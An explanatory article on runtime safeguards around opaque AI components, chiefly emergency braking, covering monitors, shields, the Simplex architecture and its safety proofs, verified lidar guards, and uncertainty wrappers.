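# Containing the uncertainty of black-box AI components at runtime

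## Opaque AI components and the idea of containing their errors

Many engineered systems contain an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by a programmer. Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues (2021), in *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems*, call any software with at least one such part an AI-based system, whether the part recognises speech, interprets images or helps to steer a vehicle. The component is often a black box, which people judge only by its inputs and outputs because they have no access to its internals or do not understand them well enough to predict its mistakes. Engineers can leave such a component unchanged and build a safeguard around it, with checks, limits and a prepared response for when a check fails. The safeguard works at runtime, while the system is in use, and is meant to protect the system's critical qualities,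 the properties whose loss is unacceptable, even though the component still makes errors.

Automatic emergency braking is a common example. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds they sell in the United States. Commercial designs are mostly secret, but Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is an open-source demonstrator that runs in a driving simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should put it in a real car. A radar tracks objects ahead, and a conventional routine computes the time to collision from their relative speed. If that time is less than four seconds, a neural network classifies the object as a pedestrian or not from the camera image. If it is a pedestrian, a brake manager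 applies full braking. The operating conditions, which are the situations the developers designed and tested the system for, are deliberately easy: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### Why ordinary quality assurance struggles

The radar arithmetic and the brake command are ordinary software, which engineers know how to check. The network is harder to check, and *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (Felderer and Ramler, 2021) traces much of the difficulty to a missing specification. In conventional development, the rules exist before the code, and testers compare the code with the rules. A learning algorithm instead searches examples for a rule that connects input to output, and nobody knows at the outset whether it will find an adequate one. No document states which arrangements of pixels make up a pedestrian,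 so testers have no specification from which to derive boundary cases.

Testers also need an oracle, meaning a source of the right answer for a given input. People label the images in a test set, but no such labels exist on the road, so a braking system has no correct description of the scene to compare with the detector's output, and would hardly need the detector if it had one. Inputs on the road also include combinations that no one anticipated. For these reasons, Felderer and Ramler regard the oracle problem as far worse in use than before release.

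In conventional software, any departure from the expected behaviour is a defect to fix, but developers accept a learned component even though it fails on some of its inputs. Felderer and Ramler note that a component with 99% accuracy fails in about one run out of a hundred. For a detector that processes ten images a second, that means a wrong answer every ten seconds on average. Finding one such image does not show that the component misses its accuracy target, because the target allows for some errors. Some of these errors can be serious. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the current state of the art cannot rule out that a perception component will sometimes miss an object altogether, and the vehicle may then hit it at full speed.

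### Degrees of access

"Black box" covers several situations, which differ in the information and access available to a safeguard. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sort them by level of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Strict black-box access lets a person design inputs, run them and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as probabilities or the activations of some neurons. White-box access gives a person full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), and lets them train it further. At any of these levels, an outsider may or may not see the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

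Suppose a carmaker buys a pedestrian detector. The detector may output only boxes drawn around people, or it may also give each box a confidence score. A monitor can then reject boxes with low scores, although nothing ensures that a score of 0.9 means a 10% chance of error. Alternatively, the carmaker may have trained the network itself and hold every weight. Even with this access, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?*, the model remains a "factual black box" for engineers, because it can have up to trillions of interacting parameters and people cannot follow how it gets from input to output without some simplified stand-in for it.

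AI auditors disagree about how much they can learn about a system from its inputs and outputs alone. Casper and colleagues consider this black-box access too weak for a rigorous audit because there are too many possible inputs to cover, the results depend on which inputs the auditor thought of, and a filter inside the product cannot be studied apart from the model it filters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also ranks it as the weakest form of access to a trained model, but treats it as the necessary minimum because it yields direct evidence about the system and works regardless of the system's internals. Both arguments also apply to safeguards. A check that uses only inputs and outputs can stay in place when the supplier replaces the network, but it has less information for catching errors.

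### Where the uncertainty comes from

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) defines a classification component's uncertainty as the likelihood that some information from the component is wrong. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty.

Model fit is the error that remains when the input is good and of the intended kind, as when the network fails to recognise a pedestrian in plain daylight. Some of this error arises because the model is too simple (bias), some because it depends too much on the particular examples in its training set (variance), and some is irreducible. Developers estimate the total error from a test set.

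The accuracy of an image recogniser also depends on resolution, light and focus, so an average over a whole test set is too pessimistic for a sharp image and too optimistic for a blurred one. Kläs observes that knowing an image has low resolution does not help a network recognise what is in it, so training tends to discard this information, even though it is a good reason to doubt the answer. This is an argument for estimating the error with a second model. Uncertainty wrappers do this by leaving the component unchanged and attaching an upper bound on the probability of error to each of its outputs.

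The third source is use outside the intended scope, where error rates from the test set no longer support any statistical guarantee. Kläs's example is a recogniser tested on German traffic signs and then used on American roads. A recogniser can also end up out of scope as signs change over time, and Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 in 2017 alone. SMIRK's requirements cover upright pedestrians only, so a person lying on the road is out of scope even in perfect light. Some boundaries are easy to check from outside the component. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) gives the example of comparing a car's GPS position with the area for which the sign recogniser was meant.

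Another common distinction is between uncertainty due to chance (aleatoric) and uncertainty due to ignorance (epistemic). *Towards Modeling Data Quality and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2024), crediting a survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, attributes aleatoric uncertainty to randomness in the data and epistemic uncertainty to a lack of observed data. More training data reduces only the epistemic kind. These two kinds do not match Kläs's classes one to one. Model fit includes both, because variance shrinks as the training set grows but irreducible error does not. The uncertainty in driving on foreign roads is mainly epistemic. The uncertainty in detecting a pedestrian in dark clothes at night is closer to aleatoric, because more training images cannot restore detail that the camera never captured, though a better camera might capture it.

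### Requirements on the component and on the system

An error in the detector and a failure of the car are different events, and engineers write different requirements for them. SMIRK's system requirement is that the car shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a system requirement more generally, as a set of unsafe states that the whole system must avoid. This definition mentions neither the perception module nor the controller.

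Regulators also set requirements for the whole car, without setting an accuracy target for any detector. The US federal rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires the braking system to operate at any forward speed between 10 and 73 km/h when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In separate prescribed tests, the car must warn the driver and brake in time to avoid hitting a pedestrian mannequin. In the tests for false activation, unprompted braking must stay below 0.25 g. Current cars still have difficulty meeting the rule. In November 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031, citing preliminary tests in which current systems had trouble at high speed and in low light (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

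The requirements on SMIRK's network are quite different. It must recognise pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy and miss no more than 7% of them within 50 m. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. These targets can explicitly allow errors because the car travels only about two metres between images at 70 km/h, so a single miss has very little effect.

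A miss rate alone, however, does not determine whether the car will hit pedestrians. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 7% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of two or more in a run of five is 1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴, or about 4.2%, already four times what the sequence rule allows. The chance of five misses in a row is under two in a million. But consecutive images are nearly alike, and misses tend to share a cause. In the extreme case, a detector with the same 7% miss rate recognises 93% of pedestrians in every image and the other 7% in none, so the car runs into people.

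Whether a detector's errors lead to a collision depends partly on when they occur and how fast the car is moving. In one simulated scenario of *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a car detected the road user in its path in 89.20% of frames and avoided every collision. In another, an obstruction hid the road user, and the car detected them in 5.12% of frames, mostly the last ones before impact, when braking was too late to help much. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) computes the probability that a car stops for a pedestrian from a table of how often its detector confuses different kinds of objects. With the same detector, that probability falls as the car's initial speed rises, because a faster car has less room to recover from an error.

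Detecting an object in most frames can also be worthless. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) describes the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle. The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system then repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and the tracking software never established where she was heading.

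Engineers can connect a model's performance to system safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to the combinations of component faults that would cause it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for an emergency braking system with a learned sign detector. The analysis assumes a working camera, uncorrupted data and no other objects that resemble the sign. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead looks for the conditions under which misperceptions lead to hazards at or below an acceptable rate. Neither is a general method, and Nolte and colleagues find that the link between model metrics and system safety still needs much research.

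### Monitor, constraint and fallback

A safeguard has three parts, all present in SMIRK. The monitor checks at runtime whether an input, output or situation is acceptable. In SMIRK this is mainly an anomaly detector, which rejects images that do not resemble the training data. A constraint is a checkable condition that an output must satisfy before it takes effect. SMIRK's rule engine contains simple constraints, such as that pedestrians do not fly, so a "pedestrian" detected in the sky cannot trigger the brakes. The fallback is what the system does instead of acting on the component's output. SMIRK withholds the brake command and leaves the driver in control.

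The emergency brake's fallback is to do nothing, which follows from the hazard analysis of Borg and colleagues. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one the driver can still avert by braking. Braking for a "ghost" can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The safeguard therefore covers only ghost braking. If the network overlooks a pedestrian, the driver is the only backup, so the same analysis would have to reach a different conclusion for a car without a driver.

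A safeguard against misses has to brake independently of the component, and it typically errs by raising false alarms, intervening when the component's output was acceptable. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an emergency brake around a learned driving model. In its first configuration, the brake triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 recorded front collisions. It also triggered in 29 of 46 sampled runs in which nothing was wrong. These figures come from replaying logs in which the car did not respond to the brake, so they measure timely triggers, not collisions avoided.

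### Trusting the component or guarding it

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two strategies for such systems. Under what they call the trustworthiness perspective, engineers seek confidence in the AI component itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and examination. Under the dependability perspective, engineers trust the component as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems, at least some of which they can verify by conventional means.

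Catastrophic failures in a critical system such as an airliner must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, which no feasible amount of testing can show by itself. Engineers normally make up the difference by understanding the design in detail, but they can't do this with an opaque component. Adding a guard reduces what engineers must show, because the guard only has to check that a property holds in the situations that actually occur. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a given block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over at the edge, regardless of what the AI does. The Simplex architecture, in which a simple verified controller takes over from a capable unverified one, is based on the same reasoning.

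The argument for scrutinising the component is that guards can miss hazards. The aircraft's guard needs only a position. A guard in a car needs the locations of pedestrians, and if it gets them from the same perception system as the main controller, it will miss whatever that system misses. Some guards work without learned perception, but Bloomfield and Rushby concede that they are crude: they brake abruptly, are prone to false alarms, and address only forward collisions, whereas one study of human accidents needed 37 categories. Better perception would allow earlier detection of danger and a gentler response. However, methods that guarantee a network's stability under small changes to its input have so far worked only for relatively simple systems, and a stable answer can still be wrong.

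Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum and place themselves near the dependability end. For cars, they propose layers of protection like those in nuclear plants, where a limitation system usually steps in before an emergency shutdown is needed. A second learned system with its own perception would catch many of the first one's errors, so a crude, verified emergency brake would intervene rarely enough to be tolerable. The guarantee would still come from the brake alone and would cover only hazards that the brake can detect without learned perception.

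## Proofs about what an outside check can enforce

Engineers can prove that a simple emergency brake works even when they can prove nothing about the AI component it guards. Computer security researchers had earlier faced the same situation with untrusted programs, and asked which rules a monitor could enforce by watching a program run. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gave a precise answer for monitors that observe each step and halt the program when it is about to break a rule, as firewalls and operating system access controls do. Such a monitor has only the observed steps as information, and cannot analyse the program's code or work out what the program would have done in other circumstances. A monitor of a black-box AI component has the same limitations, so Schneider's result also limits what it can enforce by halting.

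### Enforcing a rule by halting

Schneider describes a run of a program as a possibly endless sequence of steps, of which the monitor can observe only those taken so far. If those steps break a rule, the monitor cannot wait for a later step to repair the violation, because the program might end first. A halting monitor can therefore enforce a rule only if violations cannot be repaired. Each violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, or nothing would trigger a halt. Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties, and summarise them as "nothing bad happens".

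"Never hit an obstacle" is a safety property, but "eventually reach the destination" is not, because no stretch of driving, however long, rules out a later arrival. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing, and halting the seller would not get the service delivered.

Some rules fall outside the class because they compare several possible runs. For example, checking a ban on secret data influencing a program's output requires knowing what the output would have been with different secret data. Similarly, watching a lending model make one decision does not reveal whether it followed a requirement to ignore the applicant's sex.

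A halting monitor cannot even enforce every safety property. One example is the rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation is final and shows after a finite time. But the monitor can stop only the program, not the passage of time, so it cannot keep the wait within the limit. It can enforce a limit counted in program steps, because halting the program also stops the count.

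Physical machines run into this limit all the time. A halted program does nothing further, but a car whose controller halts at 20 m/s keeps rolling, so the safeguard needs a fallback that acts on the car. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine Schneider's account to allow for such cases. They separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and give exact conditions under which a rule is enforceable. A car's safeguard, for example, can prevent a throttle command but can only observe a lorry pulling out.

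Schneider's analysis has two practical consequences. Several monitors that each enforce one rule will together enforce all of them, so engineers can split a complicated requirement into simple parts. A monitor for a strict rule also enforces every weaker one, though it may halt runs that the weaker rule allows. Even a rule that forbids every run is enforceable, so a proof of safety does not limit the number of false alarms.

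In practice, the result also requires that the monitor can halt the program, that the program cannot tamper with the monitor, and that the monitor's input is correct and complete. To enforce "send no message after reading a file", for example, engineers must first find every way the program can send a message. A car's monitor would need an accurate account of the road, which is much harder to get.

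### Holding back and replacing outputs

Most real safeguards can do more than halt a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. They require such a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything that reaches the outside world obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves runs that already obey the rule essentially unchanged.

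With these powers, a monitor can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. One such rule requires a program that does anything to eventually perform an audit. The monitor withholds every action but lets the program continue as if each had taken effect, then releases the whole batch when the audit comes. Databases handle transactions similarly, making changes permanent only once the whole set is complete. Ligatti and colleagues prove that the technique works for any rule under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable state. The proof requires that the monitor can decide whether a finite run is acceptable and that doing nothing is acceptable.

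The last proviso weakens the guarantee considerably. If the program never performs the audit, the monitor never releases anything, and the rule holds only because nothing took effect. The monitor ensures that nothing else takes effect without the audit, but it does not make the audit happen.

Holding actions back also requires that they can wait. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email: a monitor cannot pretend to send it, wait for the reply and then decide whether it should have gone out. They add that an action may have a different effect if delayed, as a brake command does. The technique therefore suits a system that drafts documents or prepares payments better than one that steers a vehicle. Limited memory further restricts what a monitor can enforce. Monitors in the general theory may have unlimited memory, but *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021),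 which applies the theory to industrial controllers, notes that monitors with a finite number of states can enforce only some of the rules that a finite-state machine can express.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) summarises what determines a monitor's power in this line of work: which changes it may make to a run, how freely it may alter runs that already comply, and what engineers know beforehand about the paths the program can take. Engineers know almost nothing about the paths a black box can take, but they can still give the monitor more ways to intervene.

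A monitor that replaces a learned controller's actions is often called a shield. It sits between the controller and the machine, passes on any action that satisfies a written specification, and otherwise substitutes one that does. To build a shield, engineers start from the specification and a simplified model of the surroundings, and compute the states from which some available action can always keep the specification satisfied. This computation does not involve the learned controller. The shield then blocks every action that could lead out of those states. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) includes shields in its research agenda for robots and vehicles that use large AI models, as an alternative to switching to a separate safe controller.

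### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, is based on switching to a safe controller. Engineers begin with this backup controller, which can be simple enough to verify because it only has to keep the system safe. They then work out its recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can still prevent an accident. This region is smaller than the set of states in which no accident has happened yet. For example, if a car is one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s, it hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

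At runtime, the monitor reads the system's state at regular intervals and calculates which states the system could be in at the next reading if the capable controller stays in charge. If all of them lie inside the recoverable region, the capable controller continues. If not, the backup takes over immediately, while it can still succeed. The monitor only has to keep the system in states from which the backup can recover it, so it does not need to determine whether or why the capable controller has made a mistake.

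### A proof that leaves out the AI

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove a safety theorem for a version of this design in which the AI component gets a second chance before the fallback takes over. At each control step, the system proceeds as follows:

1. The AI component proposes an action.
2. The check compares the proposal with the safety constraints for the current state. If the proposal passes, the system carries it out.
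3. If it fails, the safeguard sends the violated constraints to the AI component and requests a new proposal.
4. If the new proposal passes the check, the system carries it out.
5. Otherwise, the system carries out the fallback action.

In the proof, x is the current state and S(x) is the set of actions that satisfy the safety constraints in that state. The theorem is that the action the system carries out is always in S(x), given four assumptions. First, the check is sound, so any action that passes is in S(x). Second, a safe action is always available, meaning that there is a set of states from each of which the safeguard can produce an action that is in S(x) and leads to another state in the set. Third, the system starts in this set. Fourth, the safeguard is operating in conditions where the other three assumptions hold.

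The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system carries out an action that is not in S(x). The algorithm can return only three things:

- If the action was the AI component's first proposal, it must have passed the check. The check is sound, so the action is in S(x), which contradicts the supposition.
- If the action was the AI component's second proposal, it must also have passed the check, and the same contradiction follows.
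- If the action was the fallback, it is in S(x) because a safe action is always available.

The proof assumes nothing about the AI model's architecture, training data or accuracy. It would still hold if engineers replaced the model with a random number generator, though the fallback would act far more often. A supplier can therefore retrain the model every night without invalidating the proof. The check must never pass an unsafe action, but it may reject any number of safe ones.

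The theorem covers a single step, and its assumption about staying in the safe set applies only to the fallback action. To extend the guarantee to a whole journey, the constraints must require every permitted action to lead back into the safe set. The algorithm also waits for a second proposal, so an AI component that never replies would leave a moving car without a decision. A real system needs a deadline for the reply, and the check must allow for the distance the car covers during the wait.

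### A worked example: braking for an obstacle

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the check runs every 0.1 s. The car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and its engineers assume it can brake at 5 m/s². The fallback is full braking.

Before it leaves the AI in control for another 0.1 s, the check must allow for the worst thing the AI could do, which is to accelerate as hard as possible. The car would then cover 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 20.2² / (2 × 5) = 40.8 m. The AI therefore keeps control only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 m away. In general, with speed v, control period T, maximum acceleration a and braking b, the distance d must satisfy

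d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b.

The safe set contains every combination of distance d and speed v where d ≥ v² / 2b, so at 20 m/s the car is in the set if it is at least 40 m away. Full braking keeps it there because each metre of braking shortens the remaining distance and the stopping distance equally. The check has to step in 2.8 m earlier because the AI could use the next tenth of a second to speed up.

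Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 20² / (2 × 3), or about 67 m. If the fallback starts braking at 42.8 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s (43 km/h). The engineers chose a braking constant that was too high for a wet road, and nothing reveals the error beforehand. The distance and speed readings and the check's arithmetic were all correct, and the AI may have behaved perfectly.

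If they had assumed 3 m/s² from the start, the threshold would be 70 m. The safeguard would then take over 27 m earlier even on dry roads, where most of those interventions would be false alarms. The table shows how each assumption of the theorem applies to the car.

| Assumption | In the braking example | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound check | An action passes only if the car can still stop afterwards | A programming error, or a distance reading that is too long |
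| Safe action always available | Full braking stops the car before the obstacle | Worn brakes or a wet road |
| Safe start | The obstacle is far enough away when the safeguard starts work | A crate falls off a lorry 20 m ahead |
| Valid operating conditions | The obstacle stands still and the sensors work | A pedestrian walks towards the car, or fog blocks the sensors |

### The guard's picture of the world

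The example assumed that the measured distance to the obstacle was exact. Small errors are easy to allow for. If the sensor can overstate a distance by up to 5% plus 10 cm, engineers can raise the threshold from 42.8 m to about 45.1 m and keep the guarantee. But no margin helps if the sensor misses the obstacle, because the check then has no distance to compare with the threshold.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that every guard needs two models. The local model describes the current surroundings, such as the positions of a car and everything near it. The domain model describes how things move and interact, including the physics of braking. Engineers can usually write the domain model themselves. The local model is harder, and Bloomfield and Rushby classify systems by where it comes from. In an assuredly guarded system, the local model is built by conventional, verified means, so the guard uses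 no AI. In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard depends on AI, usually for perception.

An assured guard exists for the unmanned aircraft that must stay within its block of airspace, or geofence. The local model is the aircraft's position, which needs no AI. The domain model describes how the aircraft turns, and engineers can build it from known flight mechanics. It still contains assumptions, such as how far the wind can carry the aircraft during a turn. The guard guarantees only that the aircraft stays inside the block, where it may still hit another aircraft.

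Driving is the standard case of an unassured guard. Braking is no harder to model than turning an aircraft, but the local model must also include other road users, lanes and traffic signs, which cars generally detect with learned perception. A proof can then show only that the car's actions are safe if the perceived scene is right. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) shows how to specify what perception must deliver. Engineers work backwards from the set of safe states through the controller to find the scene descriptions that lead to safe actions. The perception component must produce one of these descriptions in every safe state. This requirement is precise, but showing that the network meets it means verifying the network, which the guard was supposed to make unnecessary.

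Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an autonomous shuttle bus would need sophisticated AI perception in mixed traffic but not on its own closed track.

*Synergistic Simplex* explores a compromise in which a conventional guard uses some AI outputs. The guard finds obstacles by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, but it cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it also brakes for harmless objects beside the road. The AI's lane detector could supply this information. Bansal and colleagues model the software as a graph in which faults travel along the connections, and use it to determine which AI outputs the guard can use while still protecting the car when the AI misses an obstacle. The guard can use outputs, such as lane positions, that neither feed into the AI's obstacle detector nor depend on it. Anything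 that feeds into the detector is excluded because a single fault could then disable both the detector and its guard. The analysis leaves out outputs that depend on the obstacle detector, since they would create loops in the graph.

This theorem holds only while the lane detector is right. Bansal and colleagues defend this condition by comparing lane detection to brakes. They argue that a car that cannot find its lane is dangerous anyway, and that Simplex designs have always assumed that the brakes work. The comparison is not exact, because lane errors would not affect the guard without the link. If a lane error places a real obstacle in the next lane, the linked guard does not brake.

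The lane link makes failure more likely when both AI functions are faulty. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault alone leads to failure, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so in an unguarded car, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the guard. By the paper's formulas, the probability of failure in that case is f₁ with the original guard and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with the lane link. The paper describes the added risk as marginal, but if f₂ and f₃ are both close to 1, the guarded car is hardly safer than an unguarded one. The overall effect on safety depends on how often the two functions fail together. This is plausible in the paper's test system, where both outputs come from one end-to-end model with the same sensor inputs. The lane link's benefit is fewer unnecessary stops, which the researchers measured in simulation.

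### How many systems does this fit?

Rueß and Burton doubt that outside checks will be widely useful in the future. They discuss the Simplex design alongside three other ways to keep AI within traditional safety engineering: restricting what the AI does, collecting enough driving scenarios to cover what happens on the road, and replacing AI with conventional control where that is enough. They think these approaches work only for "a rather small class" of automated systems with some machine learning added, and not for systems that act autonomously, keep learning, and operate in surroundings that nobody can fully specify in advance.

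The argument about learning is weak for Simplex, because the *Synergistic Simplex* proof does not involve the AI model and so holds even if the model changes every day. The argument about open surroundings is stronger, because a guard needs a local model, which is harder to build without AI when the surroundings are more varied.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, later in 2022) gave a partial answer, although it was not written as a reply. The team built a guard without AI for Baidu's Apollo 5.0, a full self-driving system. They first reduced what the guard has to perceive. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know only the distance to an object, within a known error, and the line on the road that the car must not cross. It does not need to know whether the object is a pedestrian or a bicycle, how tall it is, or what is hidden behind it. Because such a guard does not classify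 objects, it cannot keep reclassifying them, as the Uber test car did with its victim in the Arizona crash.

The guard uses an existing lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering. For each pair of vertically adjacent beams, it calculates the slope between the points where they land. The slope is close to zero on a flat road, and the algorithm registers an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. The researchers used the beam angles and the sensor's height to derive how tall an object must be for the algorithm to be certain to detect it at a given distance. They say nobody has yet managed such an analysis for perception based on deep learning.

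The detection distance then gives a maximum safe speed. If the guard is certain to detect an obstacle at distance D (less a safety margin), reacts within time L and brakes at rate b, the speed v must satisfy vL + v²/(2b) ≤ D. For the simulated car, with braking of 7.5 m/s² and an obstacle 0.75 m high, the limit is 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. Stopping from that speed takes only about 21 m, so the distance at which detection is certain limits the speed, rather than the lidar's 100 m range.

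Weather can lower the limit further. The researchers use a rule of thumb that haze reduces lidar range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. In haze, the range would be 10 m, and the safe speed would fall to about 12 m/s with the same braking. In dense fog, the range would be 1 m. There would then be no guarantee at any speed, because the proof requires at least one beam to hit the ground in front of the obstacle, and the simulated lidar's nearest beam lands 3.9 m away.

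The researchers also tested the detector on recorded data from real roads. In 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision, excluding those too close for the main lidar. An automated comparison found 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had detected in several pieces, which left no real misses. This is encouraging, but the obstacle count includes the same objects in successive frames, so it represents far fewer separate situations.

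The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, so it excludes a pedestrian who walks into the car's path. It also does not cover sensor failures. The geometric proof applies to the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not to the guard's later steps, which filter out noise and group points into objects.

*Perception Simplex* therefore answers only part of Rueß and Burton's objection. It shows that engineers can place a verified guard around a complex AI system that drives in open surroundings, so guards can be used with more kinds of system than Rueß and Burton suggest, but they can still enforce only a small class of requirements. The guard can ensure that a car travelling below a certain speed in clear air does not hit a stationary object of a certain height, but not that the car gives way to a cyclist or obeys a police officer's hand signal.

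### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would extend outside checks to requirements like these by giving the check a much richer model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave and respond to it. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that, under the world model, the system meets the specification, either with certainty or with an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

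The braking example is a simple case of this scheme. Its world model consists of a stationary obstacle and the limits on acceleration and braking, its specification is that the car must not hit the obstacle, and its verifier is the inequality for d. Under the proposal, a world model only has to cover the effects that matter for the specification. It should also err on the side of caution where feasible, as the braking example does by assuming that the AI will accelerate as hard as it can.

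The wet road example shows that the guarantee can fail even when the verifier is flawless, because it holds only in the modelled world. Engineers can measure the few numbers involved in braking. To guarantee that a car gives way properly, they would also need to model how cyclists and other drivers behave, and specify what "properly" means. Bloomfield and Rushby mention Guaranteed Safe AI only briefly and call such proposals speculative.

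In their October 2026 agenda, Zheng and colleagues are more cautious about world models. They propose that large AI models help build explicit descriptions of a scene's objects, relations and constraints, and that tools test and verify the system against these descriptions. But sensor noise and unfamiliar situations can cause errors in the descriptions, so they do not want engineers to treat them as "unquestionable ground truth". A perception component should report how uncertain it is and output "unknown" when its assumptions fail, and a Simplex layer should keep a verified controller available as a backup.

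*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows for doubt about the world model by letting the verifier use a probability distribution over several models. In the braking example, engineers might put the chance that the car brakes more weakly than 5 m/s² at one in a thousand. If the rest of the model is right, the guarantee is then that the probability of a collision when the fallback has to stop the car is at most one in a thousand. The engineers would have to estimate the chance of weak braking from braking data, because the proof cannot supply it.

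## Statistical bounds on the error of a single output

Engineers can estimate an AI component's average error rate from labelled examples, but that average is too high for unusually sharp images and too low for unusually blurred ones. Uncertainty wrappers and conformal prediction make statistically guaranteed statements about individual outputs without access to the component's internals. These guarantees come from data, so they hold only while the data represent the conditions of use.

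### Why the component's own confidence falls short

Most classifiers output a score between 0 and 1 for each possible label, and people often read the top score as the probability that the label is right. According to *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, these scores are mostly not real probabilities, and they tend to be overconfident because they come from the training data. A network can learn to classify nearly all of its training images correctly, and its scores then match its accuracy on those images rather than its lower accuracy on new ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that limited or noisy training data can also make a model overconfident.

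Engineers can calibrate the scores, which means correcting them with fresh labelled data so that about 90% of the outputs with a corrected score of 0.9 are right. This helps on average, but it uses only the score. Suppose a traffic-sign recogniser gives a score of 0.95 to equal numbers of images from dry and rainy weather, and is wrong on 1% of the dry ones and 9% of the rainy ones. Calibration gives each of these images a 5% chance of error. Using a rain sensor's reading as well would separate the two groups.

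Some models produce more elaborate estimates. A deep ensemble, for example, consists of several separately trained networks, and engineers treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* points out that ensembles need a lot of computation and generally lack statistical guarantees. Built-in estimates can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, where a warning matters most. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) tested several methods on a toy problem and found that they did not necessarily behave as desired on data unlike the training data. A language model's fluent explanation can also make a wrong recommendation look credible, as *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns.

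### Building an uncertainty wrapper

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the wrapper, with traffic-sign recognition as the example. Engineers first define what counts as an error, such as a label that differs from the actual sign. They then choose features of the situation that could make errors more likely, such as rain, darkness, motion blur or a dirty lens. The values of these features can come from a rain sensor, a clock or a second network that detects rain, so the component doesn't need to use them.

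Next, engineers run the component on labelled examples and record each example's features and whether the output was right. An algorithm looks for the yes-or-no question about a single feature that best separates right outputs from wrong ones, splits the examples by the answer, and repeats this within each part. The result is a decision tree in which each end point, or leaf, stands for one type of situation. In a tree for a pedestrian detector with an overall error rate of 28%, the leaves had error rates between 5% and 93%. People can read such a tree and check whether its questions make sense.

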